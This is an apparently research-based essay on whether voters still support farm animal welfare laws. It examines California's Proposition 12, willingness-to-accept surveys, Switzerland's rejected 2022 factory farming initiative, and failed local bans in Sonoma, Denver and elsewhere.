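Californians paid more for eggs from 2015 because of Proposition 2 and the import rule. In 2018 the Legislative Analyst's Office warned them that Proposition 12 would probably raise prices again, and 62.7% voted yes, almost the same share as had voted for Proposition 2 ten years earlier. That doesn't look like widespread regret, although the increase in egg prices had shrunk by then and many shoppers may never have connected it with the law.

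A better test than another vote is to ask people what they would accept in exchange for giving up the ban. A vote couldn't settle the question, because voting to keep a ban takes as little sacrifice as voting to create it. Someone who privately wishes eggs cost less could keep voting for the ban indefinitely.

### What egg buyers would want in return

In *Willingness to Accept to reduce animal welfare*, Sakeni, Penn and colleagues (2025) asked egg buyers in California, Massachusetts and Nevada how much they would have to save before they would vote to end their state's ban on caged eggs. Willingness to accept is economists' term for the smallest compensation that would get someone to agree to a change they dislike.

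Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* describes the survey, which had 3,000 online responses. The researchers told people that a law in their state required all eggs sold there to be cage-free, to protect the hens. They then asked how much people would need to save on eggs to give up the law, starting from the price each person currently paid, and repeated the question with a much higher price.

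32.5% of respondents would not vote to end the ban, however large the saving. The researchers asked these people to guess how others in their state would answer, and calculated the average saving with and without the guesses.

| State | Price paid per dozen | Saving needed, without the guesses | Saving needed, with the guesses | Hypothetical high price | Saving needed at that price, with the guesses |
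|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $4.58 | $1.34 | $1.71 | $8.11 | $3.41 |
| Massachusetts | $4.54 | $1.33 | $1.76 | $8.25 | $3.64 |
| Nevada | $5.04 | $1.57 | $1.85 | $8.61 | $3.80 |

Both averages understate how hard it would be to win a vote for repeal. If a third of voters won't support repeal however much it saves them, it needs about three quarters of the rest to pass, and persuading that many would probably take a larger saving than the average.

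Repeal could hardly lower prices by even the average amount respondents wanted. Faunalytics cites research that cage-free farming costs farmers 8% to 19% more, while respondents wanted prices cut by 37% to 39%. Xie estimated that California's cage-free rule added 25 to 73 cents a dozen, less than half of the $1.71 saving that Californians wanted.

*Willingness to Accept to Reduce Animal Welfare* (Sakeni, 2025), a later version of the research completed as a master's thesis a month after the conference paper, gives smaller averages of $1.12 in California, $1.07 in Massachusetts and $1.27 in Nevada, or 25% to 28% of the price. The California average is still well above 73 cents. The average egg prices implied by those percentages are also lower, so the thesis results may come from a different part of the sample or a different treatment of extreme answers.

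The exact amounts aren't very reliable, though. If keeping hens out of cages is worth a fixed sum to someone, they should need the same saving to give that up whether eggs cost $4.58 or $8.11. But the average answer among Californians was twice as high at the higher price. Many people seem to have thought about what percentage discount was reasonable rather than how much they cared about hens.

People also usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Before the ban, most Californian shoppers turned down cage-free eggs at a premium of about a dollar. Now the average egg buyer wants a discount of more than a dollar to accept the return of caged eggs. Some of that difference may be concern about the eggs other people buy, which shoppers can't express through their own purchases, but some may be attachment to the way things are. The offers were also hypothetical, so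 people lost no money by refusing all of them.

Still, the answers suggest that people considered the cost of a ban. Those who ate more eggs needed a smaller saving per dozen, as one would expect, since each cent off the price saves them more over a year. Vegetarians also needed less, probably because they eat more eggs. High earners and people with more empathy for animals needed more. The low-cost theory of expressive voting gives no reason for egg consumption to matter, although a question about savings naturally leads people to imagine that repeal would pass.

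Nevada's legislators passed its ban, so people there had no earlier vote of their own to defend. They still wanted about the same percentage discount as people in the other two states.

### Polls from groups with a stake in the answer

The most direct evidence of regret is a poll by the Center for the Environment and Welfare. Lassen News' *New Poll* reports that 35% of registered Californian voters would support Proposition 12 in a new vote and that 60% favour a "legislative fix" to lower prices. If the first figure is right, support has fallen by more than 25 points since 2018.

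Staff of Berman and Company, a public relations firm, run the Center, according to The New Lede's *Another industry-led campaign targets California’s animal welfare law* (2026). The firm's founder told energy executives in 2014 that his nonprofits don't have to disclose their donors, and that he represented many farm interests under attack from the Humane Society. The Center is therefore not a neutral pollster, though nobody has publicly established who paid for this poll. The Center put the results in a newspaper advertisement timed for a 2025 House hearing on the law, according to Pork Business' *Prop 12 ‘Clucked Up’ Egg Prices*.

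The published results don't include the sample size or the full questions. The 65% who didn't support the law may include many who were undecided. It is also easy to favour a "fix" that lowers prices when the wording doesn't mention cages. In its announcement, the Center blamed the law for egg prices that had nearly tripled, but avian flu caused most of that increase. Respondents who also blamed the law may have been rejecting it in the belief that it cost them much more than it did.

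Farm Action Fund, which campaigns against a proposal in Congress to override laws like Proposition 12, released a poll of 625 registered Iowa voters conducted by the polling company Mason-Dixon. The New Lede's *Most Iowa voters oppose bid to override state animal welfare laws* (2026) reports that 45% opposed the override and 23% supported it. After hearing more about it, 52% were opposed and 30% in favour. The Fund's president, Joe Maxwell, said the group wanted to send a message to Ashley Hinson, the Iowa congresswoman behind the proposal.

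Some of the poll's questions appear to have been leading. When told that Hinson supported the override, 64% said they viewed her less favourably, although only 45% had opposed the override at first and 52% opposed it after hearing more. A spokesperson for the National Pork Producers Council, the industry's lobby group, objected that the poll measured reactions to disputed descriptions of the bill.

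The larger problem is that Iowans don't pay Californian prices for pork. Their answers are better evidence of what they think about who should make farm rules, and 74% said states should be able to set their own. Humane World Action Fund's *who opposes prop 12 fix* cites a 2022 poll in which 80% of Americans favoured a law like Proposition 12 in their own state, but that was before California enforced its pork rules. No independent poll has yet shown how many Californians would vote for the law again if they were given an accurate account of the costs.

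### What states did when eggs ran short

The egg shortage of early 2025 gave politicians a strong reason to relax cage-free rules. *Are Cage-Free Laws To Blame for High Egg Prices?* (2025), from the free-market think tank R Street, argued that state bans were keeping millions of people from buying cheaper eggs.

Nevada suspended its cage-free rule for 120 days in February 2025. Arizona postponed the final stage of its own rule from 2025 to 2034. Nevada's suspension was a short emergency measure, so it gives little evidence of whether people want cages back permanently. Arizona's delay is harder to explain as an emergency measure because it will last long after the egg shortage.

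Nevada's legislature and Arizona's agriculture department had made these rules without a public vote. California and Massachusetts, where voters had approved sales bans, kept theirs in force throughout the shortage. Perhaps officials were reluctant to overrule voters, or thought the bans were still popular. California's officials also had less power to act, because legislators there generally can't repeal a law passed by initiative without voters' approval.

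### The challenge in the Supreme Court

The pork industry had tried to overturn Proposition 12 in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), before California fully enforced it. The industry argued that the law unconstitutionally burdened trade between states, because Californians buy nearly all their pork from elsewhere and farmers in other states would have to change their barns. It did not claim that California was favouring its own farmers. The Supreme Court ruled for California by five votes to four. All nine justices rejected the idea that large effects on business in other states make a state law almost automatically invalid, but they disagreed about whether this burden was heavy enough for the case to continue. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for part of the majority, said judges had no good way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections, and that such choices belonged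 to the public and its representatives. The ruling left the industry free to ask Congress to override the law, but the case didn't test whether Californians still wanted it.

In July 2025, the federal government challenged California's egg rules with a different argument, claiming that the federal Egg Products Inspection Act of 1970 prevented states from adding their own standards. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026. Sentient Media lists the Trump administration's efforts among the attacks that Proposition 12 has survived.

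### The attempt to override the bans through the farm bill

Congress has repeatedly considered blocking state sales bans through the farm bill, a package of farm and food policy that it usually renews every five years. According to Informa Markets, amendments to the 2014 and 2018 bills would have done this, but neither made it into the final law. Another attempt failed in 2024 when the House bill did not become law.

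Hinson introduced the latest version in 2025 as the Save Our Bacon Act. *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*, a campaign page opposing it, explains that the House farm bill contains nearly identical language. That language would stop states from applying their confinement standards to meat producers elsewhere. California could still regulate its own pig farms, but its shops could sell pork from crated sows in Iowa. The provision concerns meat, so the egg rules would remain.

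The House passed its bill on 30 April 2026. The Senate's first draft left out the override provision, as Johnson reported on 23 June in *Senate farm bill reaction*. The Senate Agriculture Committee approved its bill on 16 September, still without the provision (Moynihan, 2026, *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*).

Humane World for Animals' *Major victory* (2026) announced that the Save Our Bacon Act had been defeated, but the dispute continued in December. SEJ's *House Republicans Say Save Our Bacon Push Could Tank Farm Bill Talks* (2026), quoting POLITICO on 4 December, reports that the House Agriculture chair, G.T. Thompson, was insisting that the final farm bill include some version of the provision. Other House Republicans warned that this could wreck the deal. Congress planned to leave for the holidays in mid-December, and the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats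 take control of both chambers in January.

The main supporters of a repeal are meat industry groups and politicians from farming states, who object to California setting rules for their farms. Consumers' regret doesn't seem to be driving the effort. Some farmers oppose a repeal because they now make money from the law. Maxwell, who raises hogs in Missouri and runs Farm Action Fund, told Moynihan that he gets about 5% more for the hogs he sells in California. Under a repeal, farmers like him would lose the extra income that pays for their pigs' better housing.

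### Why voters haven't repealed the laws

Voters in California and Massachusetts have not used an initiative to repeal their bans. The simplest explanation is that most people accept the bans, but a shopper who regretted her vote might also do nothing. By the estimates above, California's rules cost an average resident $10 to $22 a year, which is hardly enough to make her start a repeal campaign. Opponents can also leave the campaigning to others, since every shopper would benefit from cheaper eggs and pork.

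She may not know what the rules cost her, either. Egg prices rose so much across the country that the law's smaller effect was easy to miss, and no receipt shows how much of the price of bacon is due to Proposition 12. If she hasn't noticed the cost, we can't say she accepted it. But the shortage could also have led people to blame the law for price increases that came mostly from avian flu. If many did, it's notable that no revolt against the law succeeded, even when eggs were over $9 a dozen.

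Repealing the law is also difficult. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 12, Farm Animal Confinement Initiative (2018)* classifies the measure as a citizen-initiated state statute. To repeal it through another initiative, opponents would have to collect more than half a million signatures and then win a statewide vote.

This explains less in Massachusetts, where legislators can change or repeal a voter-approved law with an ordinary bill. When they amended Question 3 in 2021, they kept the ban on cages. They have not repealed it since, despite several years of higher pork prices.

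The pork industry's choices also offer some evidence about whether support lasted. The industry could afford to gather signatures for a repeal measure in California, and it would have a good chance of winning if only 35% of voters still supported Proposition 12. Instead, it has focused mainly on the courts and Congress. This may simply be the better investment, because a federal law would override Massachusetts's law too and prevent similar laws elsewhere, but it also lets the industry avoid another vote in California.

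## Switzerland's rejected initiative of 2022

On 25 September 2022, in a victory for Swiss farmers, 62.9% of voters rejected an initiative to end factory farming, on a turnout of 52.3%. As in California, a yes vote had almost no expected cost for the individual voter. If that were the main reason people vote for farm animal welfare, the Swiss should have voted for it too.

### What the initiative would have changed

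Sentience Politics, an animal advocacy group, launched the initiative in 2018. It would have written the protection of farm animals' dignity into the constitution and banned factory farming, giving farms up to 25 years to adapt. According to the Swiss government's summary, *Factory Farming Initiative*, the rules on housing, outdoor access, slaughter and group size would have had to be at least as strict as the 2018 standards of Bio Suisse, the organic farming association. The same requirements would have applied to imported animal products.

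Swiss law was already stricter than most. It had banned battery cages three decades earlier, and it limited how many animals a farm could keep. The table compares the limits in easyvote's voter guide *Massentierhaltung* (2022) with the organic limits in Binswanger's study of the initiative's economic effects, *Auswirkungen der Massentierhaltungsinitiative auf die Wertschöpfungskette und den Einkaufstourismus* (2022).

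| | Law in 2022 | Under the initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens raised for meat | Up to 27,000 | Up to 500 per unit, with at most six mobile houses per farm |
| Laying hens | Up to 18,000 | Up to 4,000, in two flocks |
| Regular outdoor access | Voluntary programme | Compulsory |
| Imports | No matching standard | Rules reflecting the Swiss standard |

For many cattle the change would have been modest. In *Regulierungsfolgenabschätzung Massentierhaltungsinitiative und direkter Gegenentwurf*, Vettori, Oberpriller and colleagues (2021) assessed the proposal for the federal food safety office and found that 77% of Swiss livestock were already in the voluntary outdoor programme. That figure is in livestock units, which count one cow as many chickens. Only 8% of chickens raised for meat were in the programme.

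The government offered a milder alternative, which would have made most of the existing voluntary welfare standards compulsory but left out the import rules and the organic limits on herd size. Vettori and colleagues estimated that it would cost farms 25 to 40 million francs a year by the end of the transition, compared with 400 million to 1.1 billion for the initiative. Stahl (2023) reports in *Massentierhaltungsinitiative scheitert* that opponents of the alternative feared it would put Swiss farmers at a disadvantage because it regulated only them. Parliament rejected both proposals, so voters had to choose between the full organic standard and no change.

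### The argument that Switzerland has no factory farming

The initiative defined factory farming as raising animals in ways that systematically violate their welfare for economic reasons. The government replied that Swiss law already prohibited factory farming as the initiative defined it.

Supporters campaigned on conditions in the barns, telling voters that a Swiss chicken had no more space than a sheet of A4 paper. In a newspaper article two weeks before the vote, Reye (2022) described Swiss farm animals living in groups of hundreds or thousands, and chicks growing from 40 grams to 2 kilograms in five weeks.

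The farmers' union, Schweizer Bauernverband (2022), cited an analysis that found no causal link between herd size and welfare. That is a reasonable objection to capping flocks at 4,000 hens, but it doesn't apply to the demands for more space and outdoor access, which a farm of any size can meet or fail to meet.

### The dispute over prices

The government warned that the import rules would breach trade agreements and require expensive inspections of foreign farms. It also warned that food prices would rise, and industry campaigners spoke of a 20% to 40% rise.

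The farmers' union had paid for Binswanger's study. He calculated that if farmers kept their existing flocks, the prices they received for chicken and eggs would have to roughly double. But the organic rules would have affected those two products far more than any others. He put the extra cost at 417 million francs a year for meat chickens, 247 million for laying hens, 144 million for pigs, 24 million for beef cattle and very little for dairy cows. That adds up to 832 million francs, or 15% of the products' farm value of about 5.6 billion.

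The government's assessment gives a similar answer. Vettori and colleagues' range of 400 million to 1.1 billion francs is 7% to 20% of the 5.5 billion francs that Swiss animal products were worth at the farm. Their estimate reaches 29% to 41% only before they subtract what farmers would have spent anyway over 25 years, for instance on replacing old barns. The percentage increase in shop prices would be smaller, unless processors and stores raised their own margins. An average increase of 20% to 40% across all animal products therefore looks too high, although chicken and egg prices could have risen by more.

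In the scenario Binswanger considered realistic, the number of meat chickens fell by 92%, laying hens by 66% and pigs by half, while shoppers turned to foreign meat. He left out the 25-year transition because he saw no sound basis for predicting that far ahead. His forecast also depends on the import rules failing. If foreign chicken had to meet the same standard, Swiss farmers would have a much better chance of charging enough to stay in business.

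Even the lower estimates are several times what California's rules seem to cost per person. The costs in the government's assessment come to about 45 to 125 francs a year for each of Switzerland's nearly 9 million residents.

### How support fell

gfs.bern's *1st SRG trend survey on the federal referendum of 25 September 2022* (2022), a poll for the public broadcaster, found that the initiative would have passed if the vote had been held on 8 August. In *Tierhaltungsinitiative* (2022), published on 10 August, the milk producers' association SMP urged farmers to make their case immediately, after a newspaper poll apparently put support at 55%. Schena's *2nd SRG trend survey on the federal referendum of 25 September 2022* (2022) found a narrow majority against the initiative by 4 September. On 25 September, only 37.1% voted yes.

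Hostile news coverage is unlikely to have caused the fall in support. fög's *Abstimmungsmonitor September 2022* (2022), a University of Zurich media study, rated the coverage as mixed to slightly favourable. In early September, animal rights groups released hidden-camera videos from a poultry farm. The videos brought the subject much more attention, but support kept falling. However, Stahl reports that No advertisements dominated in newspapers. The farmers' union had also formed an alliance with the main business associations, which were fighting for other proposals on the same ballot.

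It is unclear how many minds the campaign changed. In gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse September 2022* (2022), a survey of 3,112 eligible voters after the vote, 71% of those who had voted said they had known from the start how they would vote on the initiative, and 28% said they had decided during the campaign or at the last moment. Almost two thirds of these late deciders would have had to switch from yes to no for the campaign alone to explain the fall in support from 55% to 37%. Some people probably misremembered when they decided. Turnout was also 7 points higher than the first broadcaster poll had predicted, and the extra voters may have been less sympathetic to the initiative.

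### Where the initiative did well

The city of Basel was the only canton to vote yes, with 55% in favour. For neighbouring Basel-Landschaft, the canton's *Urnengang vom 25. September 2022* (2022) records 39.6% in favour. Opposition was strongest in rural Appenzell Innerrhoden, at 78%. As a constitutional amendment, the initiative needed a majority of cantons as well as of voters, so even a much better national result might not have been enough.

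In Stahl's figures, 71% of rural voters and 52% of urban voters voted no, as did 70% of men and 56% of women. Stahl cites Karel Ziehli (2023), of the University of Bern, who links both differences to meat eating, since men and rural people eat more meat on average. People who eat more meat would have paid more under the initiative, but if the meat paradox works as psychologists think, they also have more guilt to deny. Group averages can't separate the effect of higher costs from the effect of guilt.

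A majority of Swiss citizens living abroad voted yes, according to SwissCommunity's *A majority of the Fifth Switzerland supports the two OASI proposals* (2022). They would not have paid the higher prices, so their vote fits the idea that cost put residents off. In Kanton St.Gallen's *Volksinitiative «Keine Massentierhaltung in der Schweiz (Massentierhaltungsinitiative)»* (2022), 46.5% of the canton's voters abroad were in favour, compared with 22% to 35% in a group of its municipalities in the Rhine valley. But emigrants differ from people in farming villages in many other ways, and they were less exposed to the farmers' posters.

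### The reasons voters gave

In the VOX survey, voters answered an open question about why they had voted as they did. Among those who voted no, 45% first said, in some form, that existing rules were enough, and 17% first mentioned rising prices. Counting every reason given, the figures were 59% and 34%. Yes voters mostly gave ethical reasons, above all the animals' welfare.

These categories are rough. The 45% includes 8% who thought the proposal impossible to carry out, whether or not they were satisfied with the law. Within the price category, more people mentioned imports and shopping across the border (16%) than higher prices for consumers (9%). Some of that 16% may have cared about animals and expected the initiative to move production to worse farms abroad, much as Sumner and colleagues had predicted for California's eggs.

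Concern about prices could have decided the popular vote, but only if prices were the real obstacle for many people who put another reason first. The 17% of No voters who mentioned prices first amount to 10.7% of all voters. If all of them had voted yes, the initiative would have received 47.8% of the vote and still lost. If everyone who mentioned prices at all had switched, it would have received up to 58.5%.

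gfs.bern also asked voters whether they agreed with the main arguments from both sides.

| Argument | All voters who agreed | Yes voters | No voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory-like barns, with up to 27,000 chickens or 1,500 pigs, are unworthy of Swiss farming | 64% | 91% | 48% |
| Existing law doesn't do enough to protect animals' welfare and dignity | 44% | 84% | 20% |
| The standard would raise food prices and burden consumers | 71% | 64% | 76% |
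| Labelled products already provide enough of what the initiative demands | 61% | 24% | 83% |
| Swiss law is among the world's strictest and needs no tightening | 59% | 14% | 87% |

Most yes voters expected higher prices, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people vote for animal welfare because they haven't thought about the cost.

Voters' opinions about the law were much more closely related to how they voted than their opinions about prices were. Combining the answers with the result implies that about 9% of those who thought the law strict enough voted yes, compared with 86% of those who disagreed. Among those who expected prices to burden consumers, about 33% voted yes, compared with 54% of those who disagreed. The relationship with opinions about the law is partly circular, because saying the law needs no tightening is almost the same as voting no. People may also adopt their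 side's arguments after deciding how to vote.

Comparing income groups helps test whether personal cost drove the result without relying on the reasons voters gave. Higher food prices take a larger share of a poor household's budget, so if cost had been the driver, poorer voters should have been more opposed. Support was between 35% and 40% in every income group, with no significant difference. However, voters with more education were more supportive, which may complicate the comparison.

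### Parties, farmers and money

Political orientation predicted the vote better than anything else in the survey. Support for the initiative ranged from 86% on the far left to 6% on the far right. It was 85% among Green sympathisers and 71% among Social Democrats, but only 19% among supporters of the Centre and about 10% among those of the two main parties to its right.

This is probably because people choose parties that share their views on regulation and the environment, and those views also shape how they see a farming law. Party recommendations seem to explain less. Only 3% of no voters mentioned a recommendation from a party, relatives or anyone else, although people may not notice or admit such influence. The Green Liberals recommended a yes, but their supporters split evenly.

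Support for the initiative also varied with trust in farmers, from 63% among voters who trusted them least to 15% among those who trusted them most. Most voters have never inspected a poultry barn, so their view of how the animals are doing depends largely on whether they believe farmers or campaigners. Apparent satisfaction with the law may therefore partly reflect trust in the farmers who have to follow it.

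The organisers reached a similar conclusion. Naoki Peter, co-president of Sentience Politics, published a post-mortem by Philipp Ryf, who had helped lead the campaign. Ryf thought they had made too many demands at once, built alliances too late and had far less money than their opponents. Above all, they had no credible farmers on their side until late in the campaign, and he concluded that farm policy can't change without producers.

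The survey gives some support to his doubts about the number of demands. Nearly two thirds of voters, including almost half of those who voted no, disliked the largest barns, but only 37% accepted the whole package. A proposal limited to those barns might have done much better. Still, agreeing with a slogan in a survey is easier than voting for a law, and opponents of the narrower proposal would also have campaigned on costs and imports.

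The effect of campaign spending is the least certain. The side with more money won, and support fell while it was spending. But every comparable region saw the advertisements, so nobody can say how much they contributed to the initiative falling 13 points short of a popular majority. On this evidence, satisfaction with existing law explains more of the defeat than prices do, and trust in farmers probably explains part of that satisfaction.

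### Was there still a gap?

The vote-buy gap can exist even when an initiative fails. If 37% of voters wanted to make the organic standard compulsory and a smaller share of the animal products people bought already met it, some Swiss voters were also supporting a ban on products they bought.

Production figures can put an upper limit on that share. Organic rules require outdoor access, and only 8% of Swiss meat chickens were in the outdoor programme. If no more than 8% of Swiss-raised chicken met the standard, the gap was at least 29 points. By Woolley's formula, about 32% of the people who bought Swiss chicken that didn't meet the standard voted to ban it.

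The gap may have been much smaller for eggs. According to Binswanger's figures, farms within the organic flock limit kept about a third of Swiss hens. If all their eggs met the rest of the standard, the gap would be only about 3 percentage points, though some of those farms presumably did not meet its other requirements.

These estimates exclude imports, which supplied over 40% of the chicken and eggs that Swiss people ate, and they use what farmers produced as a proxy for what shoppers chose. The evidence for animal products as a whole is even weaker. Schweizer Bauer's *Wie wird die Massentierhaltungs-Initiative abschneiden* (2022) reports that 7,670 of nearly 49,000 farms were organic, or about 16%, but farms differ in size and some raise few animals. In a reader's comment on Swissinfo, a pig farmer put organic purchases at about 13%. He had invested in straw beds and outdoor runs in 1996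 and sold his pork under a supermarket's welfare label until the buyer asked him to leave the scheme because too little of the meat was selling. Either figure would imply a gap of more than 20 points, but neither measures sales of organic animal products.

The size of the gap also depends on the welfare standard used. By livestock units, far more than 37% of Swiss animals already had regular outdoor access, so there would be no gap on that requirement alone. That access can't be attributed entirely to shoppers who paid extra for labels, because a government programme encouraged farms to provide it.

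Of the no voters, 83% agreed that labels already offered enough choice. A free rider would disagree, as did Vettori and colleagues, whose assessment for the government treats animal welfare as a public good that the market undersupplies. But these voters may have thought that people who want organic chicken should buy it and let others choose for themselves. If so, their votes did not conflict with their shopping.

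## Other rejected measures, and support when costs are stated

On 5 November 2024, voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large animal farms, and voters in Denver, Colorado, rejected a ban on slaughterhouses. Neither measure would have restricted what local shops could sell, so most residents had little to lose as shoppers. Both measures still lost by wider margins than the Swiss proposal had two years earlier.

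### Sonoma County's Measure J

Measure J would have banned medium and large "concentrated animal feeding operations", an American legal term for farms that confine many animals. Potter writes in *Mixed results for CA measures to end factory farming* that big dairy and poultry farms would have had to downsize significantly. The measure could have directly affected between 11 and 21 farms, according to Ag Alert's *Sonoma County farmers celebrate Measure J defeat*.

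Sonoma County's *Official Election Results* (2024) record 36,268 votes for the measure and 205,985 against, or 15.0% in favour. (The county's own figure of 14.24% includes blank ballots.)

In earlier votes on cages and crates, support rose with the Democratic share of the vote. Kamala Harris won 71% of Sonoma County's presidential vote on the day it voted on Measure J. But even if every vote for the measure came from a Harris voter, only about a fifth of her voters would have supported it. On the same ballot, 68% of the county's voters backed a sales tax for libraries, so they were not against paying for public causes in general.

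Opponents raised more than $1.7 million, much of it from the California Farm Bureau and other agricultural groups. Ag Alert puts the total for both sides at just over $2 million, which suggests opponents had about five times as much money as supporters. Both sides relied heavily on donors from outside the county because they thought a win there could start a wider movement.

### Denver's votes on slaughter and fur

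Denver's Ordinance 309 would have banned building, maintaining or using a slaughterhouse in the city from 1 January 2026. The city had only one, a lamb plant belonging to the employee-owned company Superior Farms. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the plant would have had to close, eliminating 160 jobs. The ordinance lost by 64.3% to 35.7%, according to the University of Denver's student newspaper, DU Clarion.

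The proposed ballot title mentioned workers but not the price of meat. It said the city would have to give priority in job training to residents "whose employment is affected by the ordinance", according to the text the state's veterinary association published in CVMA's *Denver Initiative 309* (2024).

Opponents warned of much larger losses. A voter guide from Voice Media Group cites a Colorado State University report whose worst case was 2,787 lost jobs and $861 million less economic activity. The sponsors, Pro-Animal Future, replied that the report left out benefits to health and the environment, including lower carbon emissions from raising and slaughtering lambs. The Colorado Sun pointed out that emissions would fall only if the slaughter didn't move elsewhere. The lambs would also gain nothing if a plant in another city killed them instead.

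By mid-October, opponents of the ban had raised $1.9 million and supporters about $303,000 (Rubino, 2024, *Meat industry donates big to defeat Denver slaughterhouse ban*). The Meat Institute, a trade group, gave $250,000 and Superior Farms more than $171,000. Opponents also included several unions and the Denver Democratic Party, according to Mondaq.

On the same day, Denver voters also rejected Ordinance 308, the same sponsors' proposed ban on making and selling most fur products, with 42.1% in favour. Most people seldom buy fur, so voting yes would have cost them almost nothing, even if they had been certain that their vote would decide the result. If voters supported animal welfare whenever it cost them little, the fur ban should have passed easily.

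The low-cost theory of expressive voting can accommodate both results, but it loses some of its usefulness in doing so. Voting no has as little consequence for the voter as voting yes, and a Denver resident may have found it more satisfying to stand up for 160 workers, or for people's freedom to wear what they like, than for animals. (One of the opposing committees was called Hands Off My Hat Denver.) The theory then predicts that people vote for what they like to support, but not what that will be.

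### Sioux Falls and Oregon

In November 2022, a narrower slaughterhouse ban in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, failed with 48% of the vote, 12 points more than Denver's ban received. According to the City of Sioux Falls' *Slaughterhouse House Ordinance*, it would have prevented new slaughterhouses within the city limits but let existing ones continue and even expand on their sites. A forecaster quoted by the think tank Rethink Priorities said that the group behind the measure simply didn't want a plant nearby and had no objection to slaughterhouses outside the city, so the higher vote doesn't mean that people in Sioux Falls care more about animals.

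Oregon's Initiative Petition 28, the most sweeping proposal, never reached the voters. It would have removed exemptions from the state's animal cruelty laws, making it a crime to hunt, fish or slaughter animals for food, with exceptions only for self-defence and good veterinary practice. According to Ballotpedia's *2026 will be the first even-numbered year since 1966 without an initiative* (2026), no earlier American measure would have criminalised all of these activities.

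The campaign needed 117,173 valid signatures to get the initiative on the November 2026 ballot. It submitted 142,784, but state officials found only 104,262 valid, 11% short of the requirement. *Oregon initiative that would have banned most killing of animals* (Shumway, 2026) reports that this was the third attempt and the closest to qualifying. The campaign had raised more than $300,000 and could pay people to collect signatures. Opponents included leaders of both main parties, farmers, the fishing industry and Oregon's federally recognised tribes. The initiative did not exempt the tribes' treaty rights to hunt and fish.

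A failed petition is poor evidence of what voters think, because the number of signatures depends heavily on money and organisation, and people may sign just to let others vote. Defeat at the ballot would not have been unusual either, as Oregon's voters have rejected 285 of the 444 initiatives, on all subjects, that they have decided since 1902.

### Polls on banning factory farming

Polls had suggested that much more radical measures than cage bans might do well. In October 2017 the Sentience Institute, an American research group, surveyed 1,094 adults. Anthis (2017), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017*, reports how many agreed with various statements, leaving out people who had no opinion:

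- 48.9% supported a ban on factory farming;
- 47.4% supported a ban on slaughterhouses;
- 32.5% supported a ban on animal farming;
- 97.5% said that eating animals is a personal choice and nobody has the right to tell them what to do.

The last answer is hard to reconcile with the others, because people would have very little choice about eating meat in a country without slaughterhouses. Support for banning slaughterhouses and support for banning animal farming also differed by 15 points. Some people may have wanted to keep farms for eggs and milk, but others probably hadn't thought through what a ban on slaughterhouses would involve.

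Support for banning factory farming is easier to understand. In the same survey, 75.4% of respondents said they usually bought products from animals that were treated humanely. Someone who believes this can support a ban on factory farms without expecting it to affect the food they buy.

Bailey Norwood and Susan Murray of Oklahoma State University were surprised by the slaughterhouse result, so they repeated the question in 2018 and got 47% again. They then asked the people who had agreed whether they had known that they wouldn't be able to eat meat without slaughterhouses. Of these, 27.1% said no. Not counting them as supporters lowers support to 34%. The true figure may be lower still, because some people may have been too embarrassed to admit that they had misunderstood the question.

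More recent polls give similar figures for factory farming. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* puts support for a ban at 56% in Britain and 45% in the United States. Sentient Media cites a 2023 poll by the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, in which 75% favoured a ban on *new* factory farms. As in Sioux Falls, a proposal that spares existing businesses seems to attract more support, although the two American figures come from different pollsters.

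### Asking again, with arguments

In 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* tested how well support for a slaughterhouse ban holds up. Respondents read that members of Congress were proposing to make slaughterhouses illegal, along with an explanation of what a slaughterhouse is and an argument for each side. Supporters said that killing animals is wrong and can't be humane. Opponents said that people have a right to eat meat, and that current practices are humane and keep meat affordable. Half of the first survey's 700 respondents also had to explain their answer, as did everyone in a second, larger survey.

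| Version | Respondents | Support, weighted to match the population | Support, unweighted | Opposed, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments only | 350 | 20.4% | 16.5% | 62.7% |
| Arguments, and asked for reasons | 350 | 7.9% | 11.5% | 75.3% |
| Second survey: arguments, and asked for reasons | 2,698 | 15.7% | 16.6% | 67.7% |

Support was far below the 43% that the 2017 survey found when people with no opinion are included. The best figure is probably the 15.7% from the larger survey, which has a margin of error of about 3 points. The 7.9% is much less reliable. Before weighting, asking for reasons lowered support by only 5 points in the first survey, which is narrowly within the range that chance could explain. Also before weighting, people in the second survey who had to give reasons were as supportive as people in the first who didn't. Rethink Priorities suggests that the second survey's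 many other questions about animals may have made people more sympathetic.

It is harder to say which change lowered support, because the new version defined slaughterhouses, presented a concrete bill, gave arguments and drew its respondents from a different source. The argument in favour was also hard for anyone who eats meat to accept, and one about suffering or pollution might have kept more support. Opponents also told respondents that current practices are humane, which is disputed.

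Denver's 35.7% falls between the two sets of polls. Its voters had heard months of arguments from both sides, so we might expect a result closer to 16%. But they were deciding about one plant and could go on eating meat after a yes vote, whereas Rethink Priorities asked about a nationwide ban.

### Adding a price

None of these questions told people how much they would have to pay. In the Rethink Priorities version, opponents mentioned affordable meat, but only as one point among several. The German pork survey by Uehleke and Hüttel stated prices, and an expensive rule for everyone was still more popular than a cheap label. So stating a price doesn't necessarily eliminate support for better treatment of animals, at least in a survey where nobody has to pay it.

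The evidence from real votes is less clear. Californians received an official warning about higher prices in 2018 but not in 2008, and the yes vote hardly changed. But the warning didn't include the size of the increase, which may matter more than the mention of it. Woolley estimates that an extra cost of $10 a year would reduce support for a measure by 15 to 20 points among people who buy caged eggs, enough to turn a comfortable win into a close contest.

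Candidates can avoid the problem by not mentioning the price. Faunalytics' *Political Animals* describes a study that tested eight proposals on food policy. Only one, stronger farm regulations to reduce the number of animals on factory farms, made a candidate more popular than proposing no change. The study predicted that a candidate with this policy would win 61% of the vote in a two-person race, and 55% among conservatives. In 2024, Sonoma County voted on a similar measure that would have affected particular local farms, and 15% of voters supported it.

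### Which features go with defeat

The table compares the two California measures that passed with three that failed. Massachusetts's Question 3, which resembled Proposition 12, passed by an even wider margin.

| Measure | Yes | Scope | Who would pay | Local producers affected | Was a price prominent? | Organised opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
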